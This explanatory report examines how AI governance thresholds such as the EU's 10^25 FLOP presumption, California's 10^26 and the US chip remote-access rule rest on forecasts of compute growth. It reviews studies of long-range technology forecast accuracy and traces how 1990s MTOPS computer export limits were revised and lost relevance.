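# Long-range compute and workforce forecasts as a basis for AI governance thresholds

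## What are AI governance thresholds, and where do forecasts enter them?

An AI governance threshold is a number in a rule above which extra duties or controls apply to an AI model or to the company behind it. It may be set in terms of the computation used to train the model, the number of users, the company's revenue, or the processing power of the chips in a data center. Legislators use thresholds to place heavy duties on only a few very capable models, and a company can usually check for itself whether it exceeds one. But the number stays fixed until someone amends the rule, while the quantity it limits may grow several-fold a year, so whoever chooses the number relies on a forecast of the next few years, even if they never state it.

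### Training compute and how to count it

The best-known AI thresholds are based on training compute, the total amount of arithmetic used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of the Nvidia A100, a data-center chip that performs up to 312 trillion of these operations a second. Running at full speed for a week, one A100 performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. Reaching 10^25 FLOP would take about 53,000 of these chips one week, or 5,300 chips ten weeks. In practice it would take considerably longer, because no real training run keeps its chips at peak speed throughout.

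One can also count from the model's side. A language model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from tokens, which are short pieces of text. For the usual designs, training takes roughly six FLOP per parameter per token:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens of text therefore takes about 10^25 FLOP. Training one with ten times as many parameters on the same text takes about 10^26, one order of magnitude more. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) cite a practical advantage of this measure: it combines model size and amount of data in one figure that developers can estimate without much trouble.

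There is less agreement on what to include in the total. Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to count only pre-training, the one large run that produces the basic model, because fine-tuning (later, smaller rounds of training) usually added only around 1%. European legislators chose to count everything that improves the model before release, including fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. The wider count now works better, since developers use far more compute for training after the pre-training run than they did in 2024. Neither total includes inference compute, the arithmetic that a finished model uses to answer its users.

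### Why regulators start with compute

Regulators would most like to know what a model can do and how much harm it might cause, but nobody can measure either before the model exists. A developer can estimate training compute before the run begins, because it knows months ahead how many chips it has reserved and for how long. Heim and Koessler base their case for compute as a first filter largely on this timing, but they also give other reasons. More compute tends to bring more capability, a relationship researchers have measured in scaling laws. A cloud provider can confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the model's design. A compute threshold is hard to evade, because a developer who uses less compute to stay below it will generally end up with a weaker model. And because cost rises in proportion to compute, a high threshold does not affect small firms.

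They concede that tests of a model's abilities track risk more closely than compute does, but such tests are laborious and need a model to test, and user numbers are not available until after launch. They would therefore use compute only to decide who must notify the authorities and examine their models carefully, and use the results of that examination to decide which safeguards a model needs. This is a good argument for using compute as an easy first step before a closer examination. The argument weakens as the consequences based on compute alone become heavier, because compute is a loose guide to capability and algorithmic progress (better methods that reach the same capability with less compute) keeps changing the relationship.

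The Commission's guidelines show how loose the link can be between training compute and what a law is meant to cover. They use a lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, as a sign that a model is "general-purpose", provided it can generate language, or images or video from text. A chess program or speech transcriber trained with 10^24 FLOP falls outside the definition because it can do little else. The Commission also changed this figure between its consultation in spring 2025 and the final text in July, because it had decided that some of its reference examples, small models from academic and non-profit groups, did not represent what the law should cover.

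### The thresholds now on the books

The European Union's AI Act has the most developed scheme. If a general-purpose model's training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the law presumes that the model has "high impact capabilities" and therefore carries systemic risk, roughly the risk of large-scale harm across the EU market. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing this threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider may know this before training starts, because developers of large models allocate their compute in advance, as PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* notes. The provider may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. If it doesn't, or if the Commission rejects the argument, the provider must evaluate the model, including by adversarial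 testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

A model below 10^25 FLOP can still be subject to these duties if the Commission designates it on other grounds, which Annex XIII of the Act lists. One ground is the model's reach. According to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the law presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to it.

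The EU amended the Act in the summer of 2026, but mostly to postpone duties for other kinds of AI system. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that the obligations for general-purpose models kept their timetable. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 on the European Commission's *Article 51* page still sets the threshold at 10^25 and lets the Commission change it. The Act's explanation of "high-impact capabilities", reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111* page, is capabilities that equal or surpass what the most advanced models can do. That standard moves with the frontier, the largest or most capable models of the day, while the number used as a proxy for it stays fixed unless the Commission changes it.

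In the United States, the training-compute thresholds enacted so far are in state law. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a "frontier developer" as a company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Such a company must publish a transparency report when it releases such a model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. If the company and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer" and must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in 2025 with a test based on the cost of compute. Later amendments replaced this with California's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027.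 Unlike the European rules, neither state's law lets a provider argue that its model is harmless despite its size.

The US federal government briefly had its own thresholds of 10^26 operations. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 attached reporting duties to that figure, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The Commerce Department announced the AI Diffusion Rule that same month. According to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025), the rule required an export license for the weights (the trained parameters) of unpublished models at or above 10^26 operations. The Trump administration declined to enforce it, so both thresholds ended through political decisions before growth in compute could make them outdated.

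The newest US threshold measures hardware. It comes from an interim final rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, which came into force on 19 November 2026. The rule formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights. It also addressed a gap in the older chip controls, which stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced American chips but let them rent time on those chips in countries such as Malaysia. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a license for advanced chips if they know that a foreign data center gives, or will give, certain companies access to more than 12 million "aggregate total processing performance". These are companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, another country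 under a US arms embargo, or Macau. Separate sites count together if they share work as one system. Data centers that already provide this much access have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a license.

Total processing performance, or TPP, is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Aggregate TPP is the sum over all the chips. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 15,832, and the National Law Review (2026) calculates that 758 of them exceed the limit. With the newer B300, 223 are enough. The Diffusion Rule would have let exporters ship 26.9 million TPP per customer per year without a license, more than twice the new limit, although it counted shipments and the new rule counts access.

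TPP measures speed and training compute is a total, so comparing the American and European figures requires a conversion. Chips with a combined 12 million TPP perform 7.5 × 10^17 16-bit operations a second. At 40% of peak speed, a reasonable assumption for a large training run, they would take a little over a year to reach 10^25 FLOP, or about half that time in 8-bit arithmetic. A customer just under the export limit could therefore train one or two models a year at the level of training compute at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

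This rule may still change. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether existing law authorizes the entire rule.

### Four forecasts inside one number

A legislature that writes a threshold of 10^26 FLOP into a statute and expects it to stand for five years is relying on a forecast of how many models will exceed it in that time. Heim and Koessler point out that as computing gets cheaper and methods improve, the threshold covers less wealthy developers, so a rule meant for a few very large firms can end up burdening many ordinary ones.

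The legislature has also made a prediction about what those models will be able to do. The duties make sense only if models above the threshold are risky enough to deserve them and models below it mostly are not. Algorithmic progress makes smaller training runs more capable, which is a reason to lower the threshold, but experience may show that models of a given size do little harm, which would be a reason to raise it. Nobody can tell from the growth of compute alone which reason will be stronger in year five.

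A fault in a model matters more when a hundred million people depend on it than when a thousand do, but training compute is a poor measure of how many people depend on a model. The EU's test of 10,000 business users and the American revenue tests are better measures, but they are also fixed numbers. A user count that identifies a market leader one year may describe an average product a few years later, and inflation alone lowers the real value of a revenue threshold.

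Applying these thresholds takes staff. Under the AI Act, officials must judge every argument that a large model is harmless. Under the export rule, BIS reviews license applications case by case. The number of staff an office needs is roughly the number of cases times the hours per case, divided by the hours one person works. An error in the forecast of covered models therefore carries directly into the staffing forecast, which also depends on guesses about how long each case will take and whether people with the right skills will be available.

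The arithmetic of growth shows how quickly these bets come due. If the largest training run grows by a factor *g* each year, the time it needs to gain one order of magnitude is

*t* = log 10 / log *g* years

With fivefold annual growth, *t* is 1.43 years. A threshold set at the frontier on the day it becomes law is therefore one-tenth of the frontier about 17 months later, and 1/3,125 of it after five years. Other developers also cross the threshold in the meantime. A company on the same path as the leader but two years behind crosses it two years after the leader.

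The growth rate is uncertain, and the uncertainty compounds. Heim and Koessler (2024) estimate that compute grows about fourfold a year, which means tenfold every 20 months and 1,024-fold in five years. Whether growth is fourfold or fivefold matters little for a rule that lawmakers will revisit next year, but over five years it changes the projected compute of frontier models by a factor of about three.

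### What a reliable forecast would be

A projection states what follows from an assumption. For example, if the largest run keeps growing fivefold a year, it will be 3,125 times bigger in five years. That arithmetic is correct even if growth stops tomorrow. A forecast is a claim about what will happen. A legislature that uses a projected growth curve to set a threshold has made a forecast, because it is now relying on the assumption being true. A scenario describes one possible future, such as one in which an electricity shortage holds growth to twofold a year, usually without giving a probability. A prediction interval is a range with a stated probability, such as a 90% chance that the largest run in five years will be between 100 and 10,000 times the size of today's.

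A forecast's horizon is the time between the date it is made and the date it is about. Five years or more usually counts as long-range, but two or three years may already count in a field where the frontier can move by a factor of ten in 17 months.

A forecast is reliable for setting a threshold if it is accurate, calibrated and good enough for the decision. An accurate forecast is close to the outcome. A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so about nine in ten of their 90% intervals should contain the result. A well-calibrated forecast can still be of little help if its interval is too wide. If the interval runs from 100 to 10,000, a threshold that suits one end would be badly wrong at the other.

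How accurate a forecast needs to be depends on what the rule uses it for. If the frontier grows fivefold a year, a threefold error in its size equals a timing error of about eight months. That does little harm if the threshold only triggers a notice, since a few companies would file a form eight months early or late. The same error is much more serious if the threshold decides whether a data center may keep serving its customers, because it could wrongly stop that service, or wrongly allow it, for eight months.

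## How accurate have long-range technology forecasts been?

Few researchers have checked a large set of old technology forecasts against what happened. Those who have report success rates from 14% to 89%. Most of that spread comes from differences in scoring, so the figures are hard to use as they stand. However, these studies have repeatedly found that forecasts about computing and information technology did better than forecasts about most other things.

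### One hundred predictions for the year 2000

In 1967, the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright (2002) had a panel of technologists and futurists rate the list after the century ended. According to Muehlhauser's (2017) review for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, eight judges independently marked each prediction from 1 to 5. A 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 3 meant one that had not come true but still might, and a 5 meant one that made the judge wonder what the forecasters had been thinking. Albright counted a prediction as accurate if its average mark was 2 or lower, and about 45 of the 100 met that standard.

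Accuracy varied widely by field. Albright sorted the predictions into nine groups, and about 80% of those in computers and communication were correct, while no other group exceeded about 50%. The best-rated predictions included pervasive business use of computers and direct satellite broadcasts to homes. The worst included human hibernation for months at a time and mining with nuclear explosives.

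Kahn and Wiener probably expected to do far better. They wrote that they would agree with 90–95% of the estimates on the list, though what they meant by that is not obvious. Muehlhauser looked for a clue in a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, which Kahn and Wiener described as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. The top of that range is odds of five to one in favor, or a probability of 83%, so they must have given the innovations on the main list a higher chance than that. On this reading, they expected at least 83 successes and got about 45, which is very poor calibration.

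An older study, *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976), found a similar overall figure. Fewer than half of the American predictions it compared with outcomes had come true or were coming true. Technical expertise made little difference to a forecaster's accuracy.

### Forecasts with a date attached

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) used a harder test, in which a forecast succeeded only if the event happened close to the predicted year. The allowed error was 30% of the forecast horizon in either direction, so a forecast made in 2000 for 2010 succeeded if the event came between 2007 and 2013. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports that 38–39% of the forecasts in that study succeeded at horizons of up to ten years, and 14%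 at eleven years or more. The long-range forecasts did much worse even though the rule allowed them a larger error in years.

Fye and colleagues tested nine attributes of a forecast, and only the method and the horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods, such as extending a measured trend, did best overall and at predicting when something would happen, while expert panels were best at predicting whether it would happen. A regulator who sets a compute threshold already expects models to exceed it eventually and mainly needs to know when, so this result favors measured trends over panels. The forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late, so a regulator can't correct them by adding or subtracting a few years.

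New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes a related 2012 report by Carie Mullins, one of Fye's co-authors. Mullins's team extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents but could verify only 1,055 of them, fewer than half. The team also tried and failed to build a model that used the attributes it had recorded to predict which forecasts would turn out accurate.

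### Military technology in 2020

Kott and Perconti, both at the US Army Research Laboratory, collected predictions of what military technology would be like in 2020 from five 1990s sources, one of them a novel. They discarded vague statements and removed qualifiers such as "if sufficient progress is made", which left 81 plain assertions. Ten senior Army scientists then scored the statements in their own fields on a scale from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). A statement earned full credit if, by 2020, a technologically developed country had a tested system, a product on sale or a system in at least experimental use, even if it was not widely adopted. The average score was 0.76.

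Forecasts about information technology did well here too. The 38 statements about sensing, command, cyber and electronic warfare averaged 0.87, while the 43 about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65.

Kott and Perconti acknowledge that they did not count technologies the forecasters failed to foresee. A forecaster who names 20 technologies and gets 15 right scores 0.75 even if the most important weapon of the period is missing from the list. The pooled list also contains contradictions. One source predicted an electromagnetic gun on an aerial gunship, and another predicted that no ground or air platform would have one. One of them was bound to be about right, but a planner in the 1990s could not have known which.

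### Why the scores do not compare

| Evaluation | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Albright | Eight judges give an average mark of 2 or better on a five-point scale | About 45% of 100 predictions |
| Fye and colleagues | The event happens within 30% of the horizon on either side of the predicted year | 38–39% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond that |
| Kott and Perconti | A working system exists somewhere by the target year, with partial credit | Average mark of 0.76 for 81 statements |

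Suppose someone predicted in 1996 that armies would have a certain kind of drone in 2020, and the drone was in use by 2005. Kott and Perconti's assessors would give this forecast the top score, because the drone existed by the target year. It fails under Fye's rule, because with a 24-year horizon the drone had to appear between about 2013 and 2027. Albright's judges might have accepted or rejected it, since they were also rating how good the prediction was. Kott and Perconti remark that their 0.76 is far higher than Fye's 14%, but because the scoring rules differ, the gap is weak evidence of who forecast better.

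Kott and Perconti's data show how much a lenient scoring rule can raise the success rate. If only marks above one-half count as hits, 59 of the 81 statements pass (73%). If a mark of exactly one-half also counts, 66 pass (81%). They also tried a rule under which a statement passes if it pointed to a line of research that had made real progress and still attracted investment. At least 72 statements pass that test (89%), which is 16 percentage points more than under the first rule. The last rule is especially generous, because a weapon promised for 2020 and still in the laboratory can count as a success.

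Forecasters can be even more generous when they grade themselves. The futurist Ray Kurzweil claimed that 78% of his predictions were exactly right and only 3% wrong, according to Hines, a fellow futurist. Luu graded Kurzweil strictly in *Futurist predictions* and put his accuracy at 7%. Kurzweil and Luu may have graded different sets of predictions, and that choice also affects the score.

### Muehlhauser's objections

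Muehlhauser returned to the subject in 2019 to find out how much to rely on forecasts ten or more years ahead. He concluded in Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that past exercises teach us very little about this.

Many old forecasts are too vague to score. In 1964 forecasters predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but they did not define "reliable". Others predicted a central data storage facility with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. If we take that to be the internet, the forecast comes true in different decades depending on whether wide access means thousands of people, millions or billions. A 1977 forecast that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000 is specific enough to score.

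Even a precise forecast can be hard to check. A 1967 forecast put the US population aged 14 and over at about 232 million in 2000. Researchers who tried to score it found two sources that disagreed substantially, and one of them counted people from age 15.

Forecasters rarely stated probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration. Someone who got half their predictions right may have been well calibrated or badly overconfident.

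Forecasters can also score well by predicting the obvious, so a score needs a baseline, which is the score of a simple method on the same questions. Kott and Perconti cite a study of 18 scenarios for mental health care that forecasters considered in 1981. The forecasters expected nine to happen and nine not to, and 13 of these predictions (72%) proved right after 30 years. Random guessing would get nine right on average, and 13 or more about one time in twenty. Kahn and Wiener's list of 100 innovations has no such baseline, because nobody asked ordinary engineers in 1967 what they thought of the same innovations. Fye and colleagues used a model of random guessing, but Muehlhauser found the model unconvincing.

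Open Philanthropy also commissioned a new study of forecasts made at least ten years ahead, on a wider range of subjects. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins took 769 forecasts from 17 documents and judged 761 of them specific enough to assess. But the method treated each one as a prediction that something would first happen in about a given year, which works for an invention but is awkward for, say, a population figure. Muehlhauser advised against drawing major conclusions from the results.

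These objections weaken the overall percentages more than the comparisons within a study. Albright's judges applied the same scale to computing as to medicine and transport, so general leniency would not explain why computing scored higher. Difficulty might explain part of the gap, since "pervasive business use of computers" was surely a safer prediction than human hibernation. Still, three groups of researchers using different scoring rules all found that forecasts about computing or information technology did better.

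### A test with probabilities and baselines

One long-range study avoids most of these problems, though its subject is politics. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored forecasts that Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies expert judgment, had collected in 1988 and 1997. Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, giving probabilities for events within 5, 10 and 25 years. Both groups estimated which countries would openly become nuclear powers, and the 1997 group also estimated which countries' borders would change through secession, war or negotiation.

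The main measure was the Brier score. For a forecast with probability *f*, it is

(*f* − *x*)²

where *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 1. A forecaster who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't.

Tetlock and colleagues compared the forecasters with two simple baselines. One always predicts no change. The other gives every country the same probability, equal to the share of cases in which a change occurred. The second baseline is demanding because nobody could have known that share in advance. The table shows average Brier scores, where lower is better.

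| Topic and horizon | Topic experts | Other forecasters | Actual frequency | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear powers, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear powers, 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Nuclear powers, 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

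On nuclear weapons, the experts tied with the baselines at five years, when there had been hardly any change to predict, but beat the baselines and the other forecasters at 10 and 25 years. On borders, the experts also beat the baselines but did no better than people from other fields. Errors grew with the horizon on both topics, about two and a half times as fast on borders as on nuclear weapons.

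This is limited evidence that people can forecast some things 25 years ahead. The nuclear results rest on the judgments of 4 experts in 1988 and 11 in 1997, and on three countries that changed status: India, Pakistan and North Korea. The forecasters spent about a minute on each country. Tetlock and colleagues also picked topics where change is rare, to give the forecasters a chance, and they admit that these were easy questions about a fairly calm period.

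Training compute, unlike national borders, changes quickly. When the largest training run grows fivefold a year, a forecast of no change is badly wrong within months. The growth rate might stay stable, however, in which case the natural baseline is a continued trend.

### Trends, applications and dates

Albright attributes the success of the computing predictions to a trend that was already visible in 1967. Computers had been getting steadily more capable and cheaper. Falling costs let more people experiment, and their contributions helped keep the trend going. Such a trend also reflects the combined work of many companies, so a forecaster can extend it without knowing which company or design will win.

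Applications of a technology are harder to predict than the technology itself because they also depend on what people want. *The future is not what it used to be* (Kay, 1998), which looks back at the Hudson Institute's forecasts, notes that automated grocery stores became feasible but people did not want them. The consequences of a technology are harder still to predict. Wise found that predictions about the effects of new technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself.

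Kay points out that anyone who extended steady trends in 1966 would have expected far more progress in materials, transport and medicines than there was, and too little in electronics. In hindsight, computing was the trend to rely on. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) adds that extrapolation can work well but becomes less dependable if the forces behind the trend change substantially. A forecaster or regulator who extends a trend therefore needs some reason other than a smooth curve to think that those forces will last.

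Kay's remark about electronics also shows a weakness in the 80% figure. Kahn and Wiener could correctly predict which developments would occur in computing while someone extending the trend got its pace wrong, because "pervasive business use of computers" doesn't specify a quantity, which a compute threshold needs. The phrase would be equally true of an economy with a million computers or a hundred million.

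So the lesson from computing applies only in part to AI regulation. Training compute is a measurable trend, and quantitative methods have worked best on such trends. The number of companies that will cross a threshold depends partly on what they choose to build. Predicting how their models will affect the public means forecasting a technology's effects, and those forecasts have been less accurate.

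Even for compute, a forecast that researchers would call successful may be too imprecise to base a law on. Under Fye's rule, a five-year forecast can be a year and a half early or late and still count as a success. If the largest training run grows fivefold a year, an error that long would make the run about 11 times larger or smaller than predicted on the target date. An elevenfold error is slightly larger than the tenfold difference between the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP and the Californian threshold of 10^26.

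## What happened when export controls on computers used fixed performance limits?

In the 1990s the United States required a license to export computers above a certain speed to countries such as China, Russia and India. That threshold depended on a forecast, much as those in AI laws do now. Long-range forecasts have done best in computing, which should have made this a favorable case. But according to *Export Controls* (2002), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency, presidents revised the limit seven times between 1993 and January 2002 and raised it nearly a thousandfold. In 2006 officials also stopped using the unit in which the limit was set.

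### MTOPS and the license

The limits were in MTOPS, millions of theoretical operations per second. Officials calculated a computer's MTOPS from its hardware, mainly its processors' theoretical speed and the length of the numbers they handled. TPP, the unit in today's chip export rule, combines the same two factors. The highest limit ever set, 190,000 MTOPS, is 190 billion operations a second, roughly a thousandth of the peak speed of one Nvidia A100.

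From 1996 the rules depended on the buyer's country. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a Congressional Research Service report, describes four tiers. Exports to tier 1, which included Western Europe and Japan, needed no license, while applications for tier 4, which included Iran and North Korea, were likely to be refused. Tier 2 had a limit of 10,000 MTOPS. Most of the argument was about tier 3, which included China, Russia, India and Pakistan and had limits of 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers and 2,000 for military ones. To sell a faster machine, the exporter had to apply to the Commerce Department, which consulted the Departments of Defense, Energy and State. A license usually came with conditions on where the computer could be kept and how the buyer could use it.

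### How the Stanford group looked for a defensible limit

These numbers were based on a study that the Commerce and Defense departments had commissioned from Stanford University. In *Building on the Basics*, Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995) tried to find a range within which a limit would make sense. The bottom of the range was the speed of the fastest computer that governments could no longer keep from a determined buyer. The top was the computing power that important military work required. If the bottom rose above the top, no limit could be justified.

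To find the lower bound, Goodman and colleagues looked at how small a machine was, how many existed, whether dealers sold it and how easily its owner could upgrade it. Computers built in Russia, China and India could also have set the bound, but they were slower than the Western machines that anyone could get, which were workstations with several processors, such as those made by Silicon Graphics. In 1994 the company charged $128,000 for a model with two processors and $1.2 million for the same model with 18. The owner could upgrade from one to the other by plugging in more boards, without telling anyone. Goodman and colleagues put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995. The legal limit was then 1,500 MTOPS, so the government was requiring licenses for machines that, in their view, it could not control.

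For the upper bound, the researchers asked American military engineers for the minimum computing power each job needed. Several jobs, including radar image processing and the development of acoustic sensors, needed about 7,000 MTOPS. Others, such as military weather forecasting, needed 10,000 or more. A limit just above either level would allow exports of the computers those jobs required. The bound could also fall, because better software lets engineers do the same job with less computing power. The evidence for the bound was thin because the whole study took about three months and the researchers could interview only a small fraction of the teams behind some 700 defense applications.

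They then projected the lower bound forward, assuming that a new model became uncontrollable about two years after launch, when thousands were in use and a second-hand market had developed. The lower bound for 1997, about 7,500 MTOPS, therefore depended on machines already on sale in 1995. For later years they had to extend the trend, and they expected the bound to pass 16,000 MTOPS before the end of the decade. They warned that few detailed projections would stay accurate for much more than a year, and advised the government to repeat the analysis at least annually.

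The administration's limit of 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers was consistent with this analysis for about a year. The military limit of 2,000 MTOPS was never consistent with it, because 2,000 was at most half the lower bound. Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998) repeated the exercise in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* and concluded that controls were still viable but much weaker. It had become hard to find military work that was vital, within the reach of a country of concern, and dependent on computers that governments could still control.

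### How long each limit lasted

The table shows the limit for civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia. The first three dates are those of the agreement or rule, and the later ones are those of the president's announcement.

| Date | Limit (MTOPS) | Increase | Time until the next change |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 | – | 32 months |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | 7.7-fold | 23 months |
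| January 1996 | 7,000 | 4.7-fold | 42 months |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 1.8-fold | 6 months |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 1.6-fold | 7 months |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 1.4-fold | 4 months |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 3.0-fold | 12 months |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 2.2-fold | About 4 years, until the unit changed |

Three separate things went wrong with these limits: the growth forecast was too low in the long run, governments were slow to revise the limits, and MTOPS stopped measuring the risk.

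### The growth forecast

The Stanford projection looks fairly accurate through the end of the 1990s. It put the lower bound above 16,000 MTOPS by the end of 1999, and President Clinton announced limits of 12,300 in July 1999 and 20,000 in February 2000. The Bureau of Export Administration, as BIS was called until 2002, also declared the 1995 predictions correct when it released the second study. But the prediction it cited, that computers above 2,000 MTOPS would be widely available by 1997, was an easy one, because Goodman and colleagues already considered computers twice that fast uncontrollable in 1995.

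The Stanford trend would soon have fallen far behind the legal limit. The trend runs from 4,200 MTOPS in mid-1995 to 16,000 at the end of 1999, which is growth of about a third a year. The legal limit rose 27-fold in the six years after January 1996, or about 73% a year. Extending the trend to January 2002 gives about 29,000 MTOPS, less than a sixth of the limit announced that month.

That comparison probably overstates the error, because officials can set a limit above the performance that buyers could already get. Ordinary computers are a better check. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that most new desktops in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS. Under the 1996 rule, an exporter would have needed a license to send many of them to China.

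Nobody could score the forecast properly, because "uncontrollable" was a matter of judgment. At a September 1998 hearing, published as the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *GAO Report on High Performance Computers* (1999), Harold Johnson of GAO testified that the 1995 study had no empirical evidence that the computers were uncontrollable and had not assessed what countries of concern could do with them. The study's main author replied that the government's data were not good enough for such an assessment. Muehlhauser had the same trouble scoring old predictions of "reliable" weather forecasts, but in this case the vague word determined a legal limit.

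### Slow revision and the waiting period

In the 1990s, slow revision of the limits did more harm than the growth forecast. The Stanford group projected that the 7,000 MTOPS limit would be out of date during 1997, but it stayed in place until July 1999. The earlier limit of 195 MTOPS had also become outdated. By early 1993, workstation makers found that the rules treated them as supercomputer companies, and a Silicon Graphics employee challenged President Clinton about this during his visit. The administration wanted to raise the limit to 2,000 but had to negotiate with Japan, the other main supplier, and they settled on 1,500. Goodman and colleagues observed that the government tended to put off reviews until industry pressure built up.

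Congress then slowed the process further because it thought the 1996 change had gone too far. That change had required exporters to judge for themselves whether a buyer was civilian. License applications fell from 459 in 1995 to 125 in 1997, and in the 21 months to September 1997 Chinese buyers acquired 77 high-performance computers without individual licenses. American computers also turned up at a Russian nuclear weapons center and a Chinese military research institute.

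The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 1998 therefore required exporters to notify Commerce before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. If Commerce, Defense, Energy or State objected within ten days, the exporter needed a license. The president could raise this notification level, but first had to send Congress a written justification and then wait six months.

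The wait applied to the notification level but not to the licensing limit. In February 2000, Clinton announced that the notification level would rise to 12,500 MTOPS, and the change took effect on 14 August. On 30 August, he announced that the licensing limit would rise to 28,000 MTOPS immediately, but the notification level did not reach that figure until February 2001. Until then, exporters had to give notice when they sold computers rated between 12,500 and 28,000 MTOPS, even though these sales no longer needed a license unless an agency objected.

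If computers get 73% faster each year, they gain about 30% during a six-month wait. If the largest AI training runs grow fivefold each year, the rate used earlier, they would more than double in size during the same wait.

In October 2000 Congress shortened the notice period to 60 days. McLoughlin and Fergusson link this change to the notice for moving a country out of tier 3, which had been 120 days. The shorter period seems to have applied to performance levels too, because the increase announced on 2 January 2002 took effect 62 days later, on 5 March.

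### Increases without a security analysis

The 1998 act also required the president's justification to show how far other countries could supply computers between the old and new levels, list all significant military uses of such computers, and assess how those uses would affect US security. GAO reviewed the increases as they came and repeatedly found the justifications inadequate, in *Export Controls* (1999), *Export Controls* (2000), *Export Controls* (2001) and the 2002 report. The main gap was the security analysis. For the two increases of 2000, the administration took its material on military uses from the second Stanford study, which had concluded that nobody had enough information to judge which countries could use the computers productively.

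The last increase also relied on a poor forecast, which this time overestimated how soon faster computers would be widely available. To justify a limit of 190,000 MTOPS, the administration predicted that servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors, which ran at about that speed, would be widely available by early 2002, and it named ten manufacturers. GAO contacted all ten and found that by May 2002 only Unisys was making one, and some of the others had no plans to. The prediction had come from the computer industry, which had asked for the increase. Commerce told GAO that it lacked the resources for a formal study of foreign supply, and the documents it produced added little to the industry's letter.

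Defense officials told GAO that the market and the administration's view of what it could control, rather than military uses, had determined the number. Computers at or below the new limit of 190,000 MTOPS could meet 98% of the Defense Department's own computing needs. In effect, the decision no longer used the upper bound from the Stanford method. Commerce insisted that its review had been thorough. The State Department admitted gaps in the justification but thought they made no difference, because buyers could get the same power by linking smaller computers.

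### Why MTOPS stopped measuring the risk

State meant clusters, groups of ordinary computers that share a task over a network. Each computer can be well under the limit, so exporters don't need a license for any of them. In 1995, Goodman and colleagues estimated that clusters or networks of uncontrollable computers could at least adequately do about two-thirds of the weapons research and development they had examined. But they left clusters out of their lower bound because slow connections made clusters poor at problems whose parts depend heavily on one another. There was also no approved way to calculate a cluster's MTOPS.

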